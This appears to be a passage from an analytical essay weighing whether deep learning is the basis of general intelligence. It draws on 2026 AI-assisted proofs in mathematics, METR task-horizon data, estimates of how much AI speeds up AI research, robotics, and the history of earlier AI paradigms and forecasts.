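The fairest measure is therefore the score on the day a test comes out, before anyone can prepare for it. For ARC-AGI-3 that was at most 0.5%, though models could probably have scored higher with different software. In December 2025 ARC Prize (2025) still held that AGI would need new ideas. The Foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require systems to invent ideas instead of applying known ones.

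## What working systems have shown

Since September 2026, AI has helped to solve hundreds of long-standing problems in mathematics, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*. These results are the strongest sign so far that deep learning has partly developed into something like general intelligence. The main doubt about ARC-AGI scores is that developers' data may have covered the puzzles, but nobody can train a model on the answer to a problem that nobody has solved. The strength of this evidence depends on how the systems found the answers, and on whether the same ability extends to work that a computer can't check.

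### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In *OpenAI tehisaru kummutas eksponentsiaalse aja hüpoteesi*, Port describes a host choosing party guests who make demands about one another. One uncle will come only if another stays away, and Miss Sofia will come only if Mr Valter does. The host wants to know whether any guest list satisfies everyone. Each guest is a yes-or-no choice, so ten guests allow 1,024 lists, and 266 allow more lists than there are atoms in the known universe. In 3-SAT, the standard version of this problem, there are n choices and each demand involves at most three of them.

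Trying every list takes about 2ⁿ steps. Better methods had cut this to roughly 2^(0.39n), so each extra guest still multiplied the work by about 1.3. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which holds that the exponent can't fall below some fixed fraction of n. Hundreds of later papers relied on it to argue that other problems are hard. Refuting it would require an algorithm that runs in 2^o(n) steps, meaning that the exponent becomes an ever smaller fraction of n as n grows. For example, an exponent of n/log₂n would be small enough, because it is a tenth of n when n is about a thousand and a twentieth when n is about a million.

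On 26 October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm of this kind that one of its internal models had found. It counts the solutions, which is harder than finding out whether one exists. Anthropic followed within hours with *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. Both companies date their model's discovery to 16 October, according to Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026), and Anthropic reports that its model found the core algorithm without human input. Both proofs come with versions in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies every step. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* notes that OpenAI's Lean version proves a slightly slower running time than its paper does, though one still fast enough to refute the hypothesis. Neither algorithm makes any practical software faster.

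People had posed the problem and built the theory around it. After OpenAI's proof, they still had to check that the statement in the Lean files matched the one in the paper, and explain the argument to others. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT organised that work. Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that other researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

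### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers become rarer in a fairly regular way. A standard formula estimates how many there are below any number x, and below a trillion it is off by only 38,263 out of about 37.6 billion. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, implies that the error never grows much faster than √x, which is one million when x is a trillion. He conjectured that every point where his zeta function equals zero, apart from the negative even integers, has a real part of exactly 1/2.

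On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with Claude. The proof has about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files and also covers a generalised version of the hypothesis. Lean specialists confirmed the next day that it proves the original hypothesis without extra assumptions, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

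People did more here than in the refutation of ETH. Alpöge worked with Claude for about six weeks, steering it towards certain approaches while it proposed and developed arguments. For example, the proof uses a chain of constructions called theta lifts, and Claude suggested how long the chain should be, according to his notes as reported in IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026). Alpöge admits to a limited command of some of the mathematics, and he wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. James Maynard of Oxford, who won a Fields Medal for his work on primes, said that nobody yet fully understands the proof, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

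On the same day, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil announced a 900-page draft proof by a rival of Alpöge's, Alessandro Maria Masullo, who had worked without AI. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that mathematicians are still working through the draft.

### Exotic spheres

Topologists count two shapes as the same if they can stretch one into the other and back without tearing or gluing. A stricter standard also requires the change to be smooth, with no corners or creases. An exotic sphere is the same as an ordinary sphere by the first standard but not the second. John Milnor found some in seven dimensions in 1956. In 1982 Michael Freedman proved that every candidate for a four-dimensional exotic sphere meets the looser standard, but whether any fails the stricter one remained open, as MeteoWeb's *OpenAI scuote la matematica*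 (2026) explains.

On 4 December 2026 OpenAI published six papers, about 465 pages in all, in which an internal model constructs four-dimensional exotic spheres. The main paper distinguishes them from the ordinary sphere using Khovanov homology, a calculation Mikhail Khovanov devised in the 1990s. Smoothly equivalent spaces must give the same result, and the new spaces give a different result from the ordinary sphere. The model's Lean proof of the central claim uses a different method, based on counting solutions to certain equations from physics, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想*.

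The clearest human contribution to the proof is the earlier mathematics it builds on. Around 2019, Scott Morrison, Kevin Walker and Paul Wedrich extended Khovanov's calculation from knots to four-dimensional spaces, and the main paper relies on their extension. Ciprian Manolescu of Stanford, whose work the proof also uses, told *Nature* that the proof contains new ideas, according to 72news.ru's *OpenAI заявила об опровержении гипотезы Пуанкаре* (2026).

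### New concepts or skilled search

Tsvi and others had argued that models can recombine people's concepts but can't form their own. The new proofs can be read as refuting this. Lean can confirm that a step is valid, but not that it helps prove the theorem. If a proof had 100 steps with ten options at each, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ arguments to try, so a system that finds long proofs must be good at judging which intermediate statements are worth proving. Mathematicians who saw that judgement in a colleague would call it understanding. Terence Tao of UCLA said in March 2026 that mathematicians were "pretty sure" the Riemann hypothesis needed a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas. If he was right, Alpöge and Claude must have found one or the other.

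The other interpretation is that the models searched, on an enormous scale, through ideas people already had. According to The Next Web, OpenAI used about 10,000 agents (copies of a model working in parallel) for 88 hours to prove that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down. If every agent worked the whole time, that is about a century of work. In May an OpenAI model had disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be one unit apart. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads the company's mathematical work, conceded in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new". Jonathan Keating of Oxford found many familiar ideas in OpenAI's October proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, though nobody had managed to combine them before.

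Models may also have benefited from being used to attack conjectures that most experts believed, an advantage that has little to do with concepts. Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard thinks that people made slow progress on the Erdős problem because they believed the conjecture. Most complexity theorists believed ETH too, and Williams, who didn't, told AFP that he felt vindicated (The Standard, *Shock, vindication, regret*, 2026). A researcher has good reason not to devote a career to disproving something that is probably true, but a company with thousands of agents can have them try. The simpler proofs that appeared within days of the ETH announcement fit this account, although a problem usually looks easier once people know the answer.

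Outsiders also don't know how many problems the models failed to solve. A panel of mathematicians that OpenAI set up to advise it has asked AI companies to publish how they select problems, according to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether a given success was typical or rare.

Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (November 2026) describes a case in which AI-assisted search succeeded but did not lead to new theory. An elliptic curve is an equation such as y² = x³ + ax + b. Its rational solutions are those in which x and y are whole numbers or fractions, and a rule combines two of them to get another. The rank is the number of independent solutions needed to generate all the rest, apart from a finite number of special ones. Between August and November, AI-assisted searches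 raised the highest known rank from at least 29 to at least 32, using a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. Mathematicians still don't know whether ranks have a limit. No new record can prove that they don't, because the limit could be equal to or higher than that record.

The three big results differ in whether a search has a definite target. One fast algorithm is enough to refute ETH, and one exotic sphere settles whether any exist. The Riemann hypothesis is a claim about infinitely many zeros, so no example could prove it. Its proof is the best place to look for new concepts. Keating's first impression was that it used "completely different ingredients" from OpenAI's earlier one. Maynard thinks it is too early to tell deep theory-building apart from the use of existing techniques.

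If the proof contains a new concept, it should appear as a definition that was not in the literature and that mathematicians then use on other problems. The Lean files contain every definition the proof uses, so people can look for one, though that may take years. If Masullo's draft is correct and uses only standard tools, the hypothesis needed less new mathematics than Tao expected, and Tsvi's "missing update" would be the right response to Claude's success.

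Search explains the ETH result well and the spheres less well, given Manolescu's opinion of them. But skilled recombination is also most of what human mathematicians do. Litt's test for a model is whether it can invent something as original as Grothendieck's schemes. Few mathematicians ever do that, and nobody doubts that the rest are generally intelligent. Tsvi would answer that even mediocre mathematicians worked out for themselves, as children, what a chair is. That is fair, but it shifts the dispute from mathematics to early learning, where even a very difficult proof is irrelevant.

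Nobody can rerun the 2020s to measure deep learning's propensity, but in the ETH results, models from two companies found the core of the same refutation on the same day. This is better evidence of a stable ability than a single discovery, which might have been luck. However, the two trials were not fully independent, because both models had learned from the same published mathematics.

### Whether a system with tools is still deep learning

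No neural network produced any of these proofs by itself. Lean is a conventional, hand-written program that manipulates symbols according to exact rules. It is the kind of component that Marcus and other critics wanted to add to deep learning, so the new systems could count as evidence for the component reading.

Lean proves nothing new without a network. Proof checkers have existed since the late 1960s, and none came close to proving the Riemann hypothesis. The network, however, can make discoveries without Lean. OpenAI's model had its refutation of ETH a day before the Lean check was finished, and the main argument in its sphere papers is not the one in its Lean proof. In these cases Lean certified a discovery that the network had already made. Lean mattered more for the Riemann hypothesis, because nobody could have trusted 17 million lines without it.

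In the seed argument's terms, Lean looks more like a condition than a cause. It is also a known kind of condition, since developers can supply it to any model that writes code. The network operates Lean by writing text, as a person operates a calculator by pressing keys, and few people would say that using a calculator makes a mathematician only partly human. I therefore count these systems as deep learning with tools, which supports the extension reading. They support the scale reading only if tool use counts as a present method.

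Memory is the strongest case for the component reading. In September, an internal Claude model translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, running several dozen agents for 11 days and generating 6 billion tokens, according to SiliconANGLE. Anthropic gave the agents an external tool that tracked the theorems and their dependencies, partly to counter what it calls memory degradation. The network's weights stayed fixed, so whatever the agents learned about the project had to be stored in files. If long projects always need such a store, part of the intelligence lies outside the network. The store would be only a workaround, though, if a later network could learn as it works.

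### How long a task AI can finish

Mathematicians choose problems for their difficulty, so a model's proofs are a poor guide to how well it does ordinary work. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, uses tasks closer to ordinary work, although most of them involve software. Its main measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person.

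METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then gives the model tools, runs it six times on every task, and fits a curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

P is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and β sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half, so h is the time horizon.

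In late 2025 Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These figures imply a β of about 0.58, and the curve then puts the horizon at 99% success at about seven seconds. METR doesn't report a 99% figure because it would need many more very short tasks to measure one, so the seven seconds is only a rough indication of how much the horizon shrinks when higher reliability is required.

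Time horizons have grown very quickly. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. By then the measurements were becoming unreliable. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 ranged from 5 to 66 hours because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. METR (2026) had also timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated how long the rest would take.

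METR then built harder tasks. On 20 November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, it reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. It estimated that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. The models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation.

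A 27-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can replace an employee for three working days. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a definite test of success, and the people it times are new to the material. In earlier work METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when graders judged the whole result instead of running automatic tests. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that the gap between METR's tasks and real work is widening. He finds that the length of the real research tasks that OpenAI's models complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend predicts. His data mostly leave out Anthropic, but they support the view that recent progress has been fast partly because of checkable answers.

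### Driving, robots and learning on the job

If deep learning succeeds where answers can be checked and attempts are easy to repeat, it should do worse where mistakes are harmful and practice is slow. Driving fits this prediction fairly well. In 2004 the US defence agency DARPA held a race for driverless vehicles in the Mojave Desert, and the best one covered about seven miles of a roughly 140-mile course. Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a fully driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo reported in 2025 that its cars had driven 56.7 million miles without a human driver and had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than people driving in the same areas.

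So deep learning can drive, and by that measure it drives more safely than people. But Waymo's cars also use laser sensors, detailed maps of each city and remote staff who give guidance when the software can't interpret a situation. A teenager learns to drive with about 50 hours of practice and can then drive in an unfamiliar town. Waymo's record supports the claim that deep learning, with a great deal of engineering around it, can reach a high level of skill in the physical world, but not the claim that networks learn such skills as people do.

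Household robots have had even less data to learn from, because the internet contains almost no records of the forces a hand applies when it folds a shirt. They also practise more slowly than a proof-writing system, which can discard a million failed attempts overnight, because a robot that drops a glass has to stop until someone sweeps it up. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence trained a model called π0.5 on about 400 hours of recordings from mobile robots, together with much other data, and robots that used it could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in the training data. They still made mistakes that a child wouldn't. On the scale reading, these mistakes come from a shortage of data, which more robots would fix. LeCun thinks the network needs a different objective. The robots' ability to work in unfamiliar homes favours the scale reading a little, but neither side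 has a decisive experiment.

Learning on the job is a problem for AI models even when the work is done on a computer. METR notes that most professional work draws on earlier conversations, unwritten knowledge and familiarity with a particular code base. A new employee acquires this background in months, but a model with fixed weights starts each project without it unless someone has written down what the model needs. This may partly explain why Naam's real-world figures lag behind METR's, and longer time horizons don't directly measure this weakness.

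### AI that speeds up AI research

AI research falls between proofs and housework in how easily a system can learn it by trial and error. A computer can score a training method, but each attempt takes time and expensive chips, and someone must decide which methods are worth trying. The successor reading claims that deep learning systems will discover whatever method turns out to be enough for general intelligence, so it depends on how well they can do AI research.

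The best evidence comes from METR's 11-week investigation at Anthropic, which ended in late October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports the main estimate, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI and was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the reason. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* recounts that a burst of hiring or one large breakthrough might have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it lasted. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors of themselves.)

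If the company's speed has gone from 1 to 2, AI contributed about 0.8 of the increase, and the company would be moving at about 1.2 without it. AI has therefore made the company's progress roughly 1.7 times as fast. Anthropic staff reported a much larger effect in informal polls, where users of its best internal model put themselves at around 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, and a person can write code 12 times faster and still wait just as long for a training run to finish.

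The estimate has weak points. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the improvement, and the years before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also withheld from the published report most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which co-founder Sam McCandlish defended this decision, saying the evidence would give rivals a guide to going faster. Even so, the result surprised informed people. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

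Whether progress will feed on itself depends on how quickly research gets harder, which METR did not measure. The past year brought about two years' worth of progress at the old speed. If each further two years' worth multiplies the speed by 1.7, the next will take about seven months, the one after about four, and the whole infinite series about a year and a half. But if each stretch is also 1.7 times harder than the one before, each will take a year, and progress will not speed up again. Mowshowitz thinks a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. METR saw no serious bottleneck for the next 12 months, but said it had little confidence in that finding.

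The results so far are also compatible with Tsvi's position. He expected AI to speed up research but doubted that it would more than double the pace of the part that matters, and a 1.7-fold speedup is within that limit. METR also found that people still direct the work and models mainly assist them, though it saw signs that models would soon contribute more by themselves. In McCandlish's summary, AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

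The refutation of ETH may be better evidence for the successor reading than the speed-up is. If Byrnes is right that the brain runs a fairly simple algorithm that nobody has found, then a system that discovers algorithms most experts thought impossible could plausibly find it. However, researchers could state exactly what a refutation of ETH had to do and check it in a day. They have no such statement for a learning algorithm that would produce general intelligence. A model could try out candidates by training them, and small versions would take little compute to test. But Byrnes expects the right algorithm to look unimpressive until late in its development. If he is right, a low score on a small test would lead the model to discard it.

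## Earlier paradigms, expert opinion and forecasts

Since the 1950s, people have claimed that some existing form of AI was the seed of a general intelligence. One of the first such claims was about the perceptron, the direct ancestor of deep learning. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed it as a network that adjusts its connections with experience. In July 1958 the US Navy, which paid for the work, showed reporters a simulation that learned within about 50 attempts to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. The New York Times called the perceptron the "embryo" of a computer that would eventually "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence", according to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*.

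### The perceptron's limits

The perceptron had only one layer of adjustable weights, and such a network can't learn some very simple rules. Suppose it must respond only when exactly one of two switches is on. It responds if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above zero, where each x is 1 if its switch is on and 0 if it is off. It must not respond when both switches are off, so b can't be above zero. It must respond when either switch is on alone, so w₁ + b and w₂ + b are both above zero, and so is their sum, w₁ + w₂ + 2b. Since b isn't positive, w₁ + w₂ + b is at least as large as that sum. The network therefore also responds when both switches are on, which breaks the rule.

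Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book of such proofs in 1969. They also guessed that extra layers wouldn't help much. By the time Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971, most of the field had turned to hand-written rules.

The scale reading of the 1958 claim was false, because a bigger perceptron of the same design would have failed in the same way. The extension reading was much more accurate. The perceptron lacked a way to train several layers at once. Rosenblatt wrote of a "back-propagating error correction" in 1962 but didn't know how to make it work, as the roboticist Rodney Brooks recounts in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026). Other researchers worked out the method in stages from about 1970 to the early 1980s. Deep networks overtook other methods at recognising images in 2012, 54 years after the Navy's demonstration.

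A proponent may infer that a proof about one design is weak evidence about a whole research track, and that leading experts can write off a track that still has most of its achievements ahead of it. But nobody in 1958 had good grounds for the embryo claim, because a machine that sorts marked cards might lead to almost anything or nothing. The perceptron is famous today partly because its descendants succeeded, and its history is a precedent for general intelligence only if general intelligence has already arrived. A critic may infer that an essential idea can stay out of reach for decades after someone has named it. That is a good reason to distrust confident dates, but not to think the capacity is absent.

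### Symbolic AI and the alchemists

The school that displaced Rosenblatt made promises at least as large as his. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart describe a split between a group that relied on logic and a group that relied on statistics. The logic group held that minds and digital computers are both systems that manipulate symbols. In 1957 one of its members, Herbert Simon, announced that "there are now in the world machines that think, that learn and that create". He predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics admired, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs.

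*Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965) compared these promises with the results. A program by Simon and two colleagues had proved 38 of 52 theorems from a famous logic textbook, but its successors had stalled. Their chess program lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old beginner. Five government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation and got little more than an automatic dictionary. In each case, Dreyfus saw an early, dramatic success followed by sudden, unexpected difficulty.

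Dreyfus compared AI research to alchemy. Alchemists had distilled quicksilver from what looked like dirt, and this success kept them trying to turn lead into gold for several hundred years. Dreyfus granted that people did eventually make gold from lead, but only after they had abandoned the alchemists' methods and learned to change the nucleus of an atom. Two AI researchers had written that nobody had ever produced evidence of an insurmountable hurdle on the way to human intelligence. Dreyfus replied by imagining a fifteenth-century alchemist saying the same thing while looking for the philosopher's stone.

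He also argued that a chess player defines "danger" only as precisely as her current decision requires, without having to spell out the whole context, while a program needs either a crude fixed definition or an endless list of considerations. He therefore expected digital computers to do well where the rules are fully explicit, but thought everyday language was out of their reach.

Dreyfus was largely right about the limits of hand-written rules, since nobody ever wrote a set that could hold an open-ended conversation. But he also thought such work needed a different sort of machine from the digital computer, and he quoted Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who wanted one "whose natural operation is in terms of patterns, concepts, and vague similarities". A neural network fits that description fairly well, yet it runs as a program on ordinary digital chips. Dreyfus mistook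 a limit of one method for a limit of digital computers. Today's sceptics risk the same mistake when they argue from the weaknesses of LLMs to the weaknesses of deep learning.

Simon's predictions turned out better than they looked in 1965. A theorem-proving program settled the Robbins conjecture, an old algebra problem, in 1996, and IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997. Both programs belonged to the symbolic tradition, so Simon was right about what its methods could do in these two cases, but they took about four times as long as he predicted. Two years after Dreyfus wrote that no chess program could play even amateur chess, Mac Hack, a program from MIT, beat him in a game. Papert (1968) replied to Dreyfus in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus: A Budget of Fallacies*. A year later, Papert guessed wrongly about networks with more layers.

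### The first-step fallacy

Dreyfus later called the optimists' mistake the "first-step fallacy", a name he credited to Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician who had worked on machine translation. In *A History of First Step Fallacies*, Dreyfus (2012) objects to predicting final success from limited early success, and writes that climbing a hill gives no assurance of reaching the sky. In 1965 he had used the image of a man who is inching up the last branches of a tree on his way to the moon, and who resents anyone who shakes the trunk and shouts at him to come down.

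The man in the tree does get closer to the moon as he climbs, so his height is a misleading measure of progress. Bar-Hillel's experience with translation suggests a better measure, which is whether systems have begun to solve the hard problems. Translation researchers had quickly solved a great many problems, but these were the simplest, and the few that remained were very hard. For deep learning, planning and generalisation were on the critics' list in 2025, and systems have improved greatly at both. Continual learning, where there has been the least progress, looks more like the problems that remained in translation.

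Critics can make the opposite mistake. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI research for the British government and recommended ending its funding, mainly because, according to Dreyfus, all past optimistic predictions had proved disappointing. Dreyfus had more reason than most to welcome the review, but he objected to it in a letter to The New York Review of Books. Lighthill had explained the failures only by the explosive growth in the number of combinations a program must examine, so a defender of AI could answer that better programs might soon reduce that number.

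### The sceptics' own predictions

Sceptics have also made predictions with dates. On 1 January 2018 Brooks published several dozen about driverless cars, AI and spaceflight, and promised to review them every year until 2050. By August 2026 he had scored every one dated before 2030 (*House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, 2026). The table shows a selection, with results mostly from his own scoring.

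| Prediction in January 2018 | His date | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An agreed "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | Between 2023 and 2027 | LLMs filled the role in 2023, but they are deep learning |
| Stories in the popular press that the era of deep learning is over | By 2020 | Such stories appeared, and the era went on |
| A conversational agent with long-term context, in use | 2025 | Fluent chatbots spread from late 2022, with weak memory |
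| Driverless taxis in ten big US cities | Not before 2025 | Waymo served five in 2025 and planned ten for 2026 |
| A laboratory robot that carries a parcel from a van into a house | Not before 2025 | No plausible demonstration |
| A robot that gives old people physical help with several tasks | Not before 2028 | No reliable demonstration of even one task |

Brooks counts the first prediction as correct. He deserves credit for the date and for saying that researchers had already published the key work, which was the 2017 transformer paper. But he wrote "beyond deep learning", and by that wording the prediction is still open. The next big thing came from inside deep learning, as one would expect on the extension reading.

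Brooks admits that his predictions about robots and cars were, if anything, too optimistic. But most of them give only an earliest date, so they fail only if the event happens sooner. Predicting "not before 2100" for every robot would have been just as accurate so far. His dates are informative mainly because carmakers and robot companies were promising earlier ones. His predictions closest to general intelligence aren't due yet. For example, he doesn't expect a robot that seems as intelligent as a dog before 2048.

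In a 2018 essay for Nautilus, Marcus argued against the idea that deep learning could reach general intelligence by itself with a little more time and data. He said it had advanced least in reasoning and language. He added that it had no obvious way to absorb facts such as that dogs have noses, and that anyone who wanted machines to learn by reading Wikipedia should consider starting from symbols. This part of his case failed, because networks that predict text soon learned a great deal from Wikipedia without starting from symbols. Marcus also rejected a suggestion by Andrew Ng, a prominent deep learning researcher, that AI could already do, or would soon be able to do, any mental task that takes a person less than a second. He was right about this, since networks in 2018 still mistook an overturned school bus for a snowplough.

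His short-range forecasts have done better. Early in 2024 he predicted that the year would bring seven to ten models at about GPT-4's level, price wars, no huge advance and no robust fix for models inventing facts. Most of that came true, though "no huge advance" is doubtful because OpenAI released o1 that September and announced o3 in December. In 2022 he offered Elon Musk a bet on five things that AI would be unable to do in 2029, and said he would concede if it could do three of them. One was to work as a competent cook in any kitchen, and household robots remain far from that. Another was to turn arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Claude's translation of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean nearly meets that condition, three years early.

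Optimists have missed dates too. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outdo them within five years. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. He later said this had come true at Anthropic and some companies it works with, a much narrower claim. According to Fortune (2025), he also thought AGI could arrive as early as 2026, though whether it has arrived depends on the definition.

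### How soon a new paradigm might come

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence needs a new paradigm, as sceptics claim, but denies that this would delay it much. He estimates the wait with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a certain time will last about as long again. If the advance needed is as big as the transformer, which is nine years old, he estimates nine more years, with a 25% chance that it comes within three. If it is as big as modern deep learning, which is 16 years old, he estimates 16 years, with a 25% chance within about five.

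These figures follow from the assumption that the present is a random moment in the gap between two advances. Suppose a years of the gap have passed. If more than t years remain, the part already over is less than a/(a + t) of the whole. A random moment falls that early with probability a/(a + t), so

P(wait longer than t) = a/(a + t)

With a = 9, this is one half at t = 9 and three quarters at t = 3.

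The rule gives a long wait a higher probability than some other reasonable rules do. *Modelling the longevity of complex living systems* (2024) contrasts it with memoryless survival, in which a thing's chance of ending in any given year doesn't depend on its age. The extinction of species of even-toed hoofed mammals, such as deer and pigs, follows the memoryless pattern. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), which is about how long signs of alien technology might last, offers a second alternative by stating Lindy's law in terms of the average remaining lifetime. If the average remaining wait is nine years, the formula becomes (9/(9 + t))². In Alexander's version, very long waits are likely enough to make the average infinite.

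| Assumption | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | Chance of still waiting after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander's rule | 3 years | 9 years | 23% |
| The same chance every year, with the same median | 3.7 years | 9 years | 10% |
| Lindy's law with an average wait of nine years | 1.4 years | 3.7 years | 5% |

All three rules put the 25% mark within four years, so the argument for a short wait holds under each of them. It depends far more on the assumption that the last big advance was nine years ago. Alexander's list of landmarks also includes the long written-out reasoning of 2024, and someone who counted that as the last big advance would expect the next in about two years. The list also contains a gap of 43 years, from the multi-layer network of 1967 to modern deep learning in 2010. Someone who applied the rule in 1976, nine years into that gap, would have expected the next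 advance around 1985 and given a 21% chance that the wait would last as long as it did. This doesn't refute the rule, but five or so gaps are too few to show which formula is right. The study of hoofed mammals had many species to count, which made it possible to tell the patterns apart.

The argument also assumes that the next big advance will be the one that general intelligence needs. If only one such advance in three is the right kind, the chance that the next one is right and arrives within three years falls from 25% to about 8%.

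Alexander gives several reasons to expect a shorter wait than his rule implies. The number of researchers is growing very fast, and AI systems will add to it. The transformer took five years to lead to a successful product, but most of that time went into scaling up, and the computing power now exists. He also thinks the labs already have proposals that they will try as soon as scaling stops producing gains. Brooks correctly guessed that the big thing of 2023 had already been published, which lends this view some support.

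Brooks himself expects a much slower pace. In *Does until it doesn’t and doesn’t until it does* (2026) he writes that every new technology takes decades of sustained effort to become practical. Steam engines ran for 57 years before someone thought of condensing the steam in a separate chamber. Brooks predicts that no clear successor to today's artificial neurons will emerge by 2036. Alexander's rule gives a 38% chance of an advance as big as deep learning within ten years, and a 53% chance of one as big as the transformer, so the next decade should partly test the two views.

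The same essay credits neural networks with "tremendous success after success" and warns that the successes may still run out, as steam's did. Steam transformed the world for two centuries, but it lost to petrol in cars and never suited aeroplanes. The comparison is about which technology does a job best. Steam was capable of flight, as the Besler brothers showed with a steam-powered aeroplane in 1933, but by then petrol engines had been doing it better for 30 years. Deep learning could likewise be capable of general intelligence and still lose to something that gets there sooner.

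Continual learning is again the hardest case for Alexander. Some readers of Astral Codex Ten cited an argument by Steven Byrnes that no amount of later training will turn a network that learned by imitating text into one that keeps learning. If so, a laboratory would have to start again with a different kind of learner, with little help from its existing models. Another reader thought the obstacle was mostly commercial, because each customer's copy would learn different things and have to start over whenever the developer released a new model.

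### Surveys and forecasts

In a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scholarly society, 76% of respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI. The Decoder reported the result under the headline *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, but the question covered all current approaches.

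The society's own report, AAAI (2025), had 475 respondents, of whom about 20% were students, 67% gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% worked in corporate research. Respondents chose which topics to answer. About 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% those on robots and other embodied AI, so the 76% is a share of those who answered the AGI questions, not necessarily of all 475. People who work on alternatives to scaling may have been more inclined to answer. The society published the report in March 2025, before most of the progress on unfamiliar problems and open problems in mathematics.

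In the same survey, 61.8% of those who answered the reasoning questions estimated that human-level reasoning would need at least 50% symbolic techniques. This view is close to the component reading. The 50% figure is hard to interpret because there is no agreed way to count a network that writes a proof for Lean to check.

Barnett asked forecasters on the website Metaculus, *Will the first AGI be based on deep learning?* By about November 2024, the median of 267 forecasts was 95%. The mean was 85.1%, which suggests that a minority gave very low numbers. For example, if 88% of forecasters had said 95% and the rest 10%, the mean would have been about 85%.

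One person could hold both majority views. Suppose she gives 20% to the scale reading, 65% to the extension reading, 10% to a hybrid in which deep learning is the main part, and 5% to everything else. She would tell the AAAI that scaling is unlikely to be enough and answer 95% on Metaculus. The Metaculus question is also about the first AGI, whenever it arrives, so a forecaster who expects it in 2090 can still answer 95%. Some conflict remains, because someone who thinks that human-level reasoning must be three quarters symbolic would probably not describe the resulting system as based on deep learning.

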